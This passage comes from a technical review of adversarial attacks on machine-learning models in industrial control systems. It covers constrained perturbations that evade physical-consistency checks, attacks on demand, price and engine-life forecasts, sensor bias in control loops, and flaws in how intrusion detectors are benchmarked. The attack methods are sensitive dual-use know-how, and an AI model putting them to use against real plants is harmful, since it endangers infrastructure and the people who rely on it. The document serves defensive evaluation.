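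If engineers test only with inconsistent data, the residual check will catch nearly everything, and they might overestimate how safe the system is. They need to measure both the share of false records that the residual check removes and the share of consistent false records that the learned detector catches.

In some of the results, the attacker with more knowledge did worse, probably because of the search method. With seven altered meters, the network detected 89.3% of false water records when the attacker knew every sensor's reading but not the defender's model, compared with 1.1% when the attacker knew only the compromised sensors' readings. An attacker who knows all the readings stops searching as soon as the substitute model makes a mistake. One who doesn't has to find a change that works across many cases, and such a change is more likely to fool the real model too. A better-informed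 attacker could ignore the extra knowledge and use this second method.

Li and colleagues similarly found that altering more meters didn't always help the attacker, which they attribute to the additional relations. But an attacker who controls seven meters can leave any of them unchanged. A higher detection rate with more meters therefore reflects the limits of the search for an attack, and operators shouldn't treat it as protection.

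The slowest average search took 0.45 seconds. The researchers say grid SCADA systems usually sample every 2 to 4 seconds, so timing would have been little obstacle there.

### Relations learned from normal data

Writing down relations by hand takes detailed knowledge of a plant. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, propose learning them from normal data instead. They put the normal records into a matrix X, with one row per record and one column per channel, and look for weights c such that

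Xc ≈ 0

Such weights belong to the null space of X. For example, if two flow meters on the same pipe always agree, weights of 1 and −1 give a weighted sum of zero for every record. If a new record is normal, its weighted sum should also be close to zero.

In the SWaT test data, this sum averaged 0.0098 for normal records and 0.1687 for anomalous ones, about 17 times as much. In WADI, the averages were 0.0097 and 0.2327. The learned relation therefore helps distinguish anomalous records from normal ones in both systems.

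The researchers then searched for the smallest change δ that makes a classifier wrong while keeping the relation satisfied:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y · f(x + δ) < 0

The function g contains the relations, f is the classifier's output, and y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class. The CAP method adds a penalty for each condition that isn't met and increases that penalty until the condition holds. CAP can handle any differentiable relation, whereas ConAML can handle only linear ones.

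The next table compares CAP with other methods at an L2 budget of 0.4, roughly 8% to 9% of the average size of a record. A change counts as successful only if the classifier mislabels the altered record and that record satisfies the learned relation.

| Method | Uses the relation in its search | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A separate change for each record** | | | |
| CAP | Yes | 91.2% | 25.6% |
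| MoEvA2, an evolutionary search | Yes | 89.0% | 3.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | No | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| **One change for all records** | | | |
| CAP | Yes | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| ConAML | Yes | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | No | 0% | 0% |

The low scores of the unconstrained methods suggest that a consistency check would stop many attacks designed without accounting for it. They don't prove that the classifier resisted those attacks, since a change that fooled the classifier but broke the relation also counts as a failure.

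With a larger search, MoEvA2 reached 90.0% on SWaT and 28.0% on WADI, close to CAP's 90.4% and 28.8%. CAP's advantage is therefore mainly speed. The similar WADI scores from two very different methods also suggest that the budget and the relation limit an attacker there more than the choice of method does.

These percentages aren't comparable with those in the ConAML experiments. Nishad and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier. They started from normal records, so a successful attack causes a false alarm instead of hiding a real attack. They also let the attacker change every channel, including valve and pump states, and describe no rule that keeps those states at permitted values. For SWaT and WADI, they enforced only the learned relation.

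That relation is also a weak check because violations can cancel out. Nishad and colleagues suggest summing the basis vectors of the null space to get a single set of weights. Suppose meters A and B should agree, and so should C and D. The combined relation is A − B + C − D = 0. Raising A and D by the same amount breaks both original relations but still satisfies the combined one. Checking each relation separately would catch this.

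The check accepts a record if its weighted sum is at most one standard deviation above the average for normal records. If the sums follow a Gaussian distribution, the check would reject about 16% of normal records, far too many for a working plant. A practical check would need a wider tolerance, which would give an attacker more room to falsify sensor data.

### Whether learned relations are physical laws

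A null space contains every linear pattern that holds in the training data, whatever its cause. If the water tank always ran with an inflow of 36 and an outflow of 30 during training, the data would satisfy inflow − 1.2 × outflow = 0. This equation reflects how the plant was operated, not a physical law, so true readings would violate it on a day when customers use less water and the outflow drops to 20.

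The tank's real balance, however, would not appear in these data, because it involves the change in level between two readings and the method examines only one reading at a time. Engineers could add the change in each level as an extra channel.

Control logic can also produce patterns that look like physical laws. If a controller always runs exactly one of two pumps, their states (1 for on, 0 for off) add up to 1 until someone starts both. Similarly, if a valve never opened during training, a model can learn that it is always closed. Several SWaT channels stay constant in normal operation, so some of the relations learned from its data could be of this kind.

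The higher sums for anomalous records don't show whether the relations are physical laws or descriptions of how operators normally run the plant. Conservation of mass still holds when an intruder opens a valve, and accurate sensors will report readings that obey it. A relation that fails during such an attack therefore probably describes normal operation. If the intruder falsifies the readings instead, the false readings can violate a physical law. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of relation by testing each one on staged attacks in which the sensors remained accurate.

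Relations that experts write down can also hold only under certain conditions. Li and colleagues say their relations for SWaT hold when the whole system works steadily, and they removed records of unsteady operation from the data. For example, if a tank lies between two flow meters, the downstream flow can exceed the upstream flow while the tank drains.

Many physical laws are also nonlinear, so a linear relation fits them only near the conditions in the training data. Suppose the flow through a valve is 10 times the square root of the pressure difference. At a pressure difference of 4, the flow is 20, and the best linear approximation there rises by 2.5 for each unit of pressure. At a pressure difference of 9, this approximation gives a flow of 32.5, but the true flow is 30, so a check with a tolerance of 1 would raise a false alarm.

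If a relation learned from plant data is not a true physical law, a detector that uses it raises false alarms when the plant changes its operating mode. A robustness test that uses it excludes attacks that an intruder could carry out, so the model looks safer than it is. Engineers can reduce both risks by comparing each learned relation with the plant's drawings and with data from other operating modes. They can then run the robustness test's search for attacks twice, first with only the relations that they can justify physically and that the plant actually checks, and again with the learned relations added. The first result is the safer basis for a decision.

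## Forecasts, maintenance estimates and control loops

Physical relations help engineers test detectors, whose output is an alarm or no alarm. Other models in a plant produce a number, such as tomorrow's demand or the number of cycles an engine has left, and a few produce an action. Errors in a number vary in size and direction, and the harm they cause depends on the decision that uses the number.

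### Attacks on a model that outputs a number

A model that outputs a number is called a regression model. With no label to flip, an attacker tries to increase the squared error over all T steps of a forecast:

maximise Σ (y(t) − f(x + δ, t))² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x + δ, t) is the forecast for step t from the altered input, and y(t) is the true value. The attacker doesn't know y(t), because it lies in the future. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) replaces it with the model's forecast from the unaltered input plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the error and its gradient would both start at zero, and a gradient method would have no direction to follow. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a false forecast and minimises the distance between it and the model's forecast.

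An attack on a regression model has no natural threshold for success, since a 5% error may be harmless in one plant and expensive in another. Researchers therefore usually report an average error, such as the mean absolute error or the root mean square error. Neither measure distinguishes forecasts that were too high from those that were too low.

### Why the direction of a demand error matters

Underestimating demand usually costs a grid operator more than overestimating it. If the forecast is too high, power stations start up unnecessarily and the operator may have to sell the surplus at a bad price. If it is too low, the operator has to buy expensive power at short notice or, in the worst case, disconnect customers.

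*Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives a small example. Demand in some hour is either 0 or 2 MWh, with equal probability. Generation costs $10 per MWh, and each MWh of unmet demand costs another $100. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 1 MWh. If the generator is set slightly above that, at 1.1 MWh, the average cost is

1.1 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 1.1) × 100 = $56

Scheduling 2 MWh costs only $20, although a forecast of 2 MWh has a larger squared error. Some operators already deliberately bias their forecasts for this reason.

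Zhang, Wang and Hug (2021), in *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting*, calculated what load-forecast errors of up to 10% would cost at each hour of the day in a simulated grid with 30 buses, six generators and three batteries. An under-forecast generally cost more than an over-forecast of the same size. They then trained one neural network to minimise the squared error and others to minimise the cost at each hour.

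| Training aim | Average forecast error | Average extra cost over a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.36% | 22.27% |
| Cost at each hour | 5.49% | 19.21% |

The less accurate forecasts led to lower costs because they were too high more often. Errors cost least between hours 7 and 12, when demand was steady and the batteries still held plenty of energy, and most between hours 15 and 19, when demand was rising and little spare capacity remained. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (2022) analyses an energy scheduling competition in which under-forecasting also appeared to affect cost more than over-forecasting did.

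A robustness test for a demand model should therefore report over-forecasts and under-forecasts separately for each hour. An attack that lowers the forecast by 3% in the late afternoon could do more harm than one that raises it by 5% in the morning. Operators who bias their forecasts upwards have some protection against the first attack, but the bias costs them money every day.

### How far altered inputs move a demand forecast

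*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* measured the effect of such attacks on pretrained forecasting models. The table shows the results for Google's TimesFM on hourly electricity use in northern Illinois. R² is the share of the variation in demand that the forecast explains.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Mean absolute error (scaled units) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.257 | 77.4% |
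| Gradient estimated from queries, 40% of time steps altered | Queries | 0.403 | 61.2% |
| Gradient estimated from queries, all time steps altered | Queries | 0.425 | 59.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | The model itself | 0.534 | 43.5% |
| Basic iterative method | The model itself | 0.651 | 21.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | The model itself | 0.665 | 16.1% |

An attacker with a copy of the model can make the error 2.6 times as large. Altering 40% of the time steps did almost as much damage as altering all of them, so protecting half the record might not help much.

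The commercial model TimeGPT, which outsiders can only query, had an error of 0.282 on the same dataset without an attack and 0.448 with one. The error of a third model, TimeLLM, grew by a smaller proportion, from 0.480 to 0.555, but TimeGPT was still more accurate under attack than TimeLLM was without one. This isn't a fair ranking because the models received inputs of different lengths and forecast different periods. But it shows why an operator should compare the errors under attack as well as the increases.

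None of these figures includes the direction of the error or its cost. Other studies examine how such errors affect power systems. *Mind the Intention* (2026) summarises work in which false data distorted load forecasts and raised the cost of running power stations, and mentions attacks that target cost directly. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers the hours after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages, based on a forecast of how much power each group will draw. An attacker who alters the public weather data used in that forecast could lead operators to reconnect more load than the network can supply, and the restoration could fail.

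### When a larger forecast error does less harm

Kortmann and Cramer studied electricity prices instead of demand. Factories that can store their product often produce more when power is cheap, so they need to forecast the next day's prices. The researchers trained a neural network on German data to forecast 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. An optimiser then computed the cheapest production schedule that the factory's storage and equipment allowed.

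They compared an attack that maximised the forecast error with one that tried to mirror each day's prices around their mean, so that cheap hours looked expensive. The error-maximising attack produced errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factory far more. An illustrative factory that needs 1 MWh and can run in any one of three hours shows why:

| Forecast | Prices in hours 1, 2 and 3 | Average error | Hour chosen | True price paid |
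|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | €40, €60, €80 | €0 | 1 | €40 |
| Every price €30 too low | €10, €30, €50 | €30 | 1 | €40 |
| Mirrored | €80, €60, €40 | €26.70 | 3 | €80 |

If a price forecast is too low by the same amount every hour, a factory that schedules its work for the cheapest hour loses nothing, because the cheapest hour is unchanged. The same kind of error in a demand forecast would leave a grid operator short of power all day.

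The researchers applied the mirror attack to models of four industrial processes over November 2024. The attack budgets are rough multiples of the standard deviation of the input data.

| Process | Monthly saving from flexible running | Lost at a budget of 0.1 | Lost at a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and caustic soda | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
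| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the smaller budget, which the researchers consider the limit for changes a person would overlook, every process kept more than 90% of its saving. At the larger budget, the aluminium plant would have done better by ignoring prices and running steadily. For a process with similar flexibility, the attack did less harm in summer, when solar power gives prices a strong daily pattern that is hard to reverse.

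These losses are purely financial. The false prices changed the optimiser's objective but not the limits on storage and equipment, so every schedule remained safe to run. The test was severe in that the attacker had full access to the forecasting model. But the mirror attack is a simple rule, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that attacks designed around a factory's actual schedule could cost more.

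### Estimates of remaining life

Errors in maintenance models are even more clearly asymmetric, since underestimating a machine's remaining life leads to an early service, while overestimating it can lead to a failure.

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, were among the first to test models that predict equipment failure with attacks from image research. They used C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated sensor data from aircraft engines run until they fail, and dropped seven sensors whose readings never changed. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) and two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU) on the remaining 14 sensors to predict how many cycles each engine had left, then altered the readings by up to 0.3 in normalised units.

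| Model | Root mean square error without attack | Increase, fast gradient sign method | Increase, basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 231% | 394% |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 234% | 451% |
| GRU | 5.77 | 194% | 446% |

The GRU's error rose from about 6 cycles to about 32. Readings altered to fool the CNN also raised the GRU's error, to 24 cycles, so an attacker didn't need access to the GRU itself. On one engine, the attacked GRU predicted an almost constant remaining life for more than 100 cycles, which could persuade an engineer that no maintenance was due.

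The results come from 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, and the models were more accurate on these engines even before the attack. The attacker could change every sensor at every step, and the researchers didn't check whether the altered readings were physically consistent. Their main score also weights early and late predictions equally.

*ConfGuard* used the same engine data to test how altered sensor readings affect maintenance decisions. Applying the same precomputed change to every engine's readings shifted the predictions by 65.3 cycles on average. It mostly made healthy engines look worn out. The next table shows the share of 30-cycle stretches of data from healthy engines that led to an order for immediate maintenance.

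| Protection | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Training on altered examples | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Detector of unusual readings | 0% | 50.4% |
| Comparison with the engine's earlier predictions | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector of unusual readings stopped the fixed attack completely, so it would have ranked first in a test that used only that attack. However, an attacker who knew its threshold could still shift predictions by a median of 54 cycles without triggering an alarm.

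The comparison with earlier predictions works better because remaining life can't rise without a repair, and an engine uses up one cycle at a time. If the model predicted 50 cycles ten cycles ago, it should now predict about 40. With an illustrative tolerance of 15 cycles, the check would accept anything from 25 to 55. An attacker who makes a single change has to stay inside that range, but repeated small changes can move it because each accepted prediction becomes part of the history. An attacker using repeated changes still caused false maintenance orders in 63.8% of the healthy stretches.

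The percentages are somewhat uncertain because they don't fit the paper's decision rule well. As written, the rule calls for immediate maintenance only if the prediction plus a margin of 27.89 cycles is below 25, so the prediction would have to be below −2.89 cycles. That is hard to reconcile with so many false maintenance orders. The measured shifts in the predictions don't depend on this rule.

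*ConfGuard* assumes that a missed failure costs $50,000, which is 250 times the $200 cost of an unnecessary service. The fixed attack caused only unnecessary services. The paper also examined attacks that hide an approaching failure. With a simple check that predictions stayed within a plausible range, an attacker could have hidden the condition of engines close to failure in 15.1% of cases. Comparing predictions with earlier ones reduced this to zero for a single change. Both engine studies rely mainly on simulation. *ConfGuard* also includes data from a compressor on the Porto metro, but these cover only two run-to-failure episodes, too few to calibrate its check.

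### A level controller with a biased sensor

In forecasting and maintenance, a person or a schedule usually comes between the model and the equipment, but in a control loop the model's errors act directly on the process.

Suppose a controller should hold a tank at a set point of 1.0 m, but the level sensor reads 0.1 m too low. The true level is 1.0 m at first, so the sensor reads 0.9 m and the controller adds water. In this illustrative example, it corrects half of the measured error at each step:

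| Step | True level | Reading | Recorded error | Physical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 m | 0.900 m | 0.100 m | 0 |
| 1 | 1.050 m | 0.950 m | 0.050 m | 0.050 m |
| 2 | 1.075 m | 0.975 m | 0.025 m | 0.075 m |
| 3 | 1.088 m | 0.988 m | 0.012 m | 0.088 m |
| Settled | 1.100 m | 1.000 m | 0 | 0.100 m |

The tank settles at a true level of 1.1 m while the display shows 1.0 m, so the recorded error is zero even though the physical error is the full 0.1 m. By working correctly, the controller has removed the evidence of the fault from the level record. If the sensor had read 0.1 m too high, the tank would have settled at 0.9 m instead.

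A sudden bias appears in the record as a brief drop at the start. A bias that grows slowly leaves almost no trace, because the controller compensates as it grows and the reading stays close to 1.0 m. In a tank with an area of 10 square metres, the extra 0.1 m is one cubic metre of water. If that water accumulates over ten hours with an inflow of about 30 cubic metres an hour, it is 0.3% of the flow, which a balance check could easily miss.

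A residual detector that predicts the next level from recent readings would raise no alarm once the tank had settled. Engineers need a measurement that the loop doesn't control, such as a second level sensor or a manual dip of the tank. Separate safety shutdown equipment can help only if it doesn't rely on the biased sensor.

The same effect makes recorded data unsuitable for testing an attack on a controller, because the level after step 0 is already fixed, whatever the controller would have done. The test has to run on a simulator or test rig in which the process responds to the controller. The score has to use the true level, because scoring the controller on its own readings would give a perfect result here.

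### Controllers that learn by trial and error

For a tank controller trained by reinforcement learning, a natural reward is

reward = −(reading − 1.0)²

The reward is highest, at zero, when the reading equals the set point. The biased sensor gives that reading at a true level of 1.1 m. At the correct level of 1.0 m, it reads 0.9 m and the reward is −0.01. A controller that keeps learning in service would therefore learn to avoid the correct level.

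Freezing the controller after training prevents this but doesn't remove the bias. A controller that has learned to hold the reading at 1.0 m will settle at a true value of 1.1 m, as any other controller would. A reward based on an independent measurement would reveal the mistake, unless the intruder or fault has affected that measurement too.

Learned controllers also raise problems that the tank example doesn't illustrate. A conventional controller follows a short formula, so engineers can calculate how it will respond to a given false reading. A neural network may combine fifty channels, and a false value in one of them can change commands to several pieces of equipment. The false value may also create a combination of readings that never occurred in training, and the network's response could then be far too strong or too weak. Engineers can limit the damage by setting hard bounds on each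 command and on how fast it may change, but a command within those bounds can still be wrong.

Such controllers are still rare in infrastructure. Testing them with corrupted readings on working equipment is difficult because the operator would have to let a controller act on data known to be false. The tank calculation is a reason to test these controllers in a closed loop, but it can't show how often they would fail in a real facility.

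Zhao, Rieger and Zhu (2022) argue in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* that learning could also make control systems safer. They point out that engineers often don't know all the ways the parts of a large plant or grid depend on one another. They propose giving each subsystem its own learning component, which could adapt to attacks and faults that nobody planned for. But they warn that one subsystem's response to an attack can make another perform worse. A good result for each controller on its own therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the plant.

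### Systems built from several models

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) offers a way to analyse such combinations. It describes a system as a set of states, each with certain available actions. Different models may determine the action in different states. Its example is a self-driving car whose states are stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking.

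The attacker wants the system to reach a particular state, knows how the states connect, and has some chance α of forcing a chosen action in each state. If the attempt fails, the system behaves as it normally would. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

α × F(s, s′) + (1 − α) × N(s, s′)

F is 1 if the forced action leads to s′ and 0 otherwise. N is the normal probability of moving from s to s′.

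The attacker earns a reward for reaching the target, and the reward shrinks with each step taken. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three. These elements form a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty. Solving it gives the best action to attempt in each state. An attacker may therefore prefer an action that does no harm by itself but makes the target easier to reach later.

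A defender can use the same calculation to decide which model to protect. Suppose an attacker wants to make a car stop and can push it from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking with a chance of 0.5. The chance of then forcing a stop is 0.6 from decelerating and 0.2 from parking. These numbers are illustrative, and the table omits normal behaviour and repeated attempts.

| Route to a stop | Before the defence | After hardening the decelerating state |
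|---|---|---|
| Through decelerating | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Through parking | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

Hardening the decelerating state cuts the chance on that route to a sixth, but the attacker can switch to parking. The best available chance falls only from 0.30 to 0.10, and further work on the decelerating state would achieve nothing. The attacker's best choice during lane keeping has also changed, even though nobody touched the models used there. (The paper's text says that the attacker favours the state with the smaller chance of success, but its own equations imply the larger.)

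How much a component matters therefore depends on the rest of the system. In a plant, a forecasting model that is easy to fool may matter little if planners check its output against last week's demand. The same model matters much more if it feeds a scheduler directly. Ranking models by their individual robustness scores would miss this difference.

Choi and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress. They illustrate the method with a simplified car and haven't tested it on a plant. They assume that each attempt succeeds with a known, fixed probability, regardless of the sensor readings, and that a failed attempt has no side effects. But a failed attempt might raise an alarm or cause a third action that neither side intended. The method might suit a plant's start-up sequence or batch recipe well, since these consist of separate steps. Continuous quantities such as level and temperature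 would be harder to fit, because engineers would have to divide them into a manageable number of states. They would also have to estimate the chance of success in each state from closed-loop tests of the individual models.

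## How detectors are tested and what holds on real plants

Researchers mostly test detectors on recordings of a process and rarely in a closed loop. Much of the evidence comes from a few public recordings. A detector's score depends on how the researchers divided the recording, what they counted as a success and when they set the threshold. A detector with a high score may therefore still miss attacks or raise too many false alarms in a working plant.

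### The public datasets

Three of the four datasets in the table come from testbeds with physical equipment, and the fourth is a simulation.

| Dataset | Process | Channels | What the test data contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Scaled-down water treatment plant | 51 | 36 staged attacks over 4 days |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed | 127 | Staged attacks over 2 days |
| HAI | Industrial equipment connected to a simulator | Varies by version | Staged attacks |
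| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 53 | 20 types of fault, no attacks |

Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and examined SWaT closely. SWaT's six treatment stages each have their own controller. The team that recorded the data logged every sensor and actuator once a second for eleven days and staged attacks during the last four. They never repeated an attack, so the data can't show how reliably a detector catches any one type. Some attacks took a while to affect the process, and some effects continued after the attack ended. An alarm during that recovery counts as false, even though the process is still disturbed.

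The Tennessee Eastman simulation offers much more data. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, used a version with 500 runs for each type of fault. Each test run lasts 48 hours. But these are process faults, not attacks designed to avoid detection.

The most popular public dataset in the review, used in 11.8% of the papers, contains network packets from a miniature gas pipeline with a pump, a valve and a pressure sensor. SWaT was used in 9.0%, and WADI and HAI in about 1% each. Two thirds of the papers used no public dataset at all, which makes their results hard for outsiders to check.

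### Attacks that the detector has already seen

Some detectors learn from labelled attacks as well as normal data. If the same types of attack appear in the test data, such a detector can score well just by recognising them. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, measured how such detectors perform on types of attack that were missing from their training data.

Kus and colleagues tested three published classifiers for the gas pipeline: a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. The dataset has 274,628 packets, about 22% of them from 35 types of attack in seven categories. Researchers usually divide the packets at random, so nearly every type of attack appears in both the training and the test data. Kus and colleagues instead left one type or category out of the training data and measured how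 many of its packets the classifier still detected.

For some types of attack, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%, according to the abstract. The detailed results include an even lower rate. The random forest detected 97.8% of the packets in one category of malicious commands when it had trained on that category, but only 2.2% when it hadn't. The neural network's rate for another category of commands fell from 90.3% to 6.3%.

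Precision, the share of alarms that are real, rose slightly for two classifiers and fell by at most 1.6 percentage points for the third, so a researcher who looked only at precision would have missed the problem.

The classifiers did detect some unfamiliar attacks. Two of the classifiers detected almost all packets in one category without training on it. These packets contain function codes that never occur in normal traffic. A function code is a number that tells a device what kind of request a packet contains. However, the training data still included another category with similarly unusual codes. When Kus and colleagues trained the classifiers on one category at a time, the classifiers again mostly detected only attacks that closely resembled those in the training data.

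Plausible values were harder to detect than implausible ones. Of the three attack types that report random pressures, two send values far outside the normal range, and the classifiers detected them without having trained on them. The third sends values mainly within the normal range, and detection dropped sharply when the training data didn't include that attack.

Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly learned signatures of known attacks. The study covers only three classifiers and one small system, and it provides little evidence about detectors that train only on normal data. But attack recordings can influence those detectors too, if researchers use the recordings to choose channels, model settings or thresholds. A fair test would keep some types of attack out of all these choices.

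### What a score counts

About 12% of SWaT's readings come from attacks, so a detector that never raises an alarm is about 88% accurate. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find attacks.

Recall, the share of attack readings that a detector flags, gives more weight to longer attacks. Lamberts and colleagues found that a single long attack accounts for 63% of all attack readings in SWaT. A detector that catches only this attack can have a recall of 63%, while one that catches the other 35 but misses this one can have at most 37%. In their comparison, a neural detector had poor recall because it missed the long attack, although it caught most of the others.

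Some researchers score whole attacks instead of single readings. In a method called point adjustment, a detector that flags one reading during an attack gets credit for every reading in that attack. This is partly reasonable, since operators may need only one alarm to start investigating, but it also rewards detectors that raise alarms at random.

Suppose a recording has 100,000 readings, including 12 attacks of 1,000 readings each, and a detector flags 1% of the readings at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in every attack.

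| Scoring | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 1% | 12% | 0.02 |
| Whole attack credited for one alarm | 100% | 93% | 0.96 |

The alarms are the same in both rows, and they contain no information about the attacks.

Newer scores for time series are meant to avoid such errors but don't always do so. Lamberts and colleagues used SWaT to test a detector that raised an alarm at random half the time. On one of the newer scores, it beat two of the five published detectors in the comparison.

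Testing an untrained detector is a good way to check whether a high score reflects an ability to detect faults. Hartung and colleagues included an untrained neural network among the 27 methods they tested on Tennessee Eastman data. It ranked 11th with an F1 score of 0.9333, and seven trained methods had the same score to four decimal places. All eight may have flagged nearly every reading. If 87.5% of the readings were faulty, a detector that flagged every one would have a precision of 0.875, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.9333.

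Test reports would be more useful if they listed which attacks the detector caught, how long detection took, and how many false alarms it raised per day, because no single number covers everything an operator needs to know.

### From false-alarm rates to workload

A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Multiplying that by its false-alarm rate gives the number of false alarms a day.

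| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day, one decision every 30 seconds | False alarms a day, one decision every second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 86 |
| 1% | 29 | 864 |
| 5% | 144 | 4,320 |

If an operator needs 20 minutes to investigate an alarm, 3 alarms take an hour and 29 take almost ten hours. A utility with 40 pumping stations, each with a detector that has a 0.1% false positive rate, would have about 115 false alarms a day.

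The conversion is only approximate, because an operator may investigate a cluster of alarms together and some detectors produce fewer scores by scoring a whole window of readings at once. In Blakely's experiments, one neural detector produced about one score for every 20 from the detectors that scored each reading. At the same false-alarm rate per score, it would interrupt operators far less often.

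The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, and many researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score on the test data. Operators without labelled attacks can't do this, and the resulting threshold can also produce an unrealistic number of alarms. Suppose a detector's residual has a mean of 0 in normal operation and 3 during attacks, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and 12% of the readings come from attacks. The next table compares two ways to set the threshold for this detector.

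| Choice of threshold | Attack readings detected | F1 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on the test data | 83% | 0.84 | 58 |
| False-alarm budget of 0.1%, fixed in advance | 46% | 0.63 | 3 |

The first threshold gives the better score but twenty times as many false alarms. Attacks are rare in a real plant, so almost all of the alarms at that threshold would be false.

Testing a detector against a strict limit on false alarms requires plenty of normal data. In a test with 1,000 normal readings, a 0.1% false alarm rate is a single false alarm, so one more unusual reading could double the measured rate.

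### Research practice since these reviews

The papers in Lamberts and colleagues' review date from 2021 or earlier. The average paper used 1.3 datasets and compared its detector with 0.5 others, although shared data and metrics would have allowed at least six comparisons. The review found 186 different metrics and variants. Scores that treat each reading separately made up 89.8% of the metrics used, and only 16 papers used the newer time-series scores. Just 21 papers clearly linked to their code.

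Real process data have since become easier to obtain. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026) lists three datasets published in 2025: one from a laboratory batch distillation plant, one from a small continuous distillation plant, and one from an industrial process at the chemical company BASF. The BASF data have far fewer annotations than the other two. All three were made for anomaly detection in general, so they don't replace recordings of attacks.

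Some researchers now also fix the false-alarm rate in advance, as Blakely does. But the 2026 comparison of eleven detectors on contaminated SWaT data still split most readings at random and tuned its thresholds on labelled attacks.

### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested whether results from a simulator carry over to a real facility. The simulator, the Tennessee Eastman process, had 53 channels. The facility, a test loop in which liquid sodium carries heat, had 143. Both produced one row of data every 30 seconds.

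The study covered 11 detectors in four families:

- Classical detectors: principal component analysis (PCA), Hotelling's T² (which measures how far a reading lies from the normal average, allowing for correlations between channels), an isolation forest, and change-point detection.
- Neural detectors: an autoencoder and a recurrent network that forecasts the next readings.
- Dependency detectors: two models that learn which channels normally vary together.
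- Causal detectors: three models that try to learn which channels influence which others.

Each detector trained on normal data from one process and then had to find artificial disturbances that Blakely had added to the recordings. The comparison used seven of the nine disturbances because the other two needed equipment that the simulated plant doesn't have.

The disturbances had to be comparable although the two processes share no equipment. Blakely therefore scaled them to each channel. If ℓ is the channel's lowest permitted value and S is the width of its permitted range, the size of a disturbance comes from

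x = ℓ + S × b

where b is a random number between 0 and 1. There were four levels of severity, and the main results use the second. At this level, b has the channel's normal average and usually a standard deviation of 1/6. For a tank with a permitted range of 0 to 6 metres, for example, that is a standard deviation of 1 metre, even if the level normally varies by only a few centimetres. These disturbances are often large, but they never leave the permitted range, so an ordinary limit alarm can't detect them.

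Blakely set the allowed false-alarm rate at 0.1% before seeing any results. The table covers six of the seven disturbances. It shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged, first on the simulator and then on the plant.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flows | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
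| Small changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Control loop becoming unstable | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Related channels shifted together | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| Sensors becoming less precise | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |

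The best classical detector flagged every disturbed reading for six of the seven disturbances on the simulator and for five on the plant. The neural detectors' performance dropped much more on the plant, where they flagged at most 12% of the disturbed readings for any disturbance, including the two that could occur only there.

The seventh disturbance replayed earlier readings, and every family of detectors scored 0.00 on it in both processes. Replayed readings are real ones from normal operation, so a better model of normal data would probably not help much. A defense needs other evidence, such as proof that a reading is recent.

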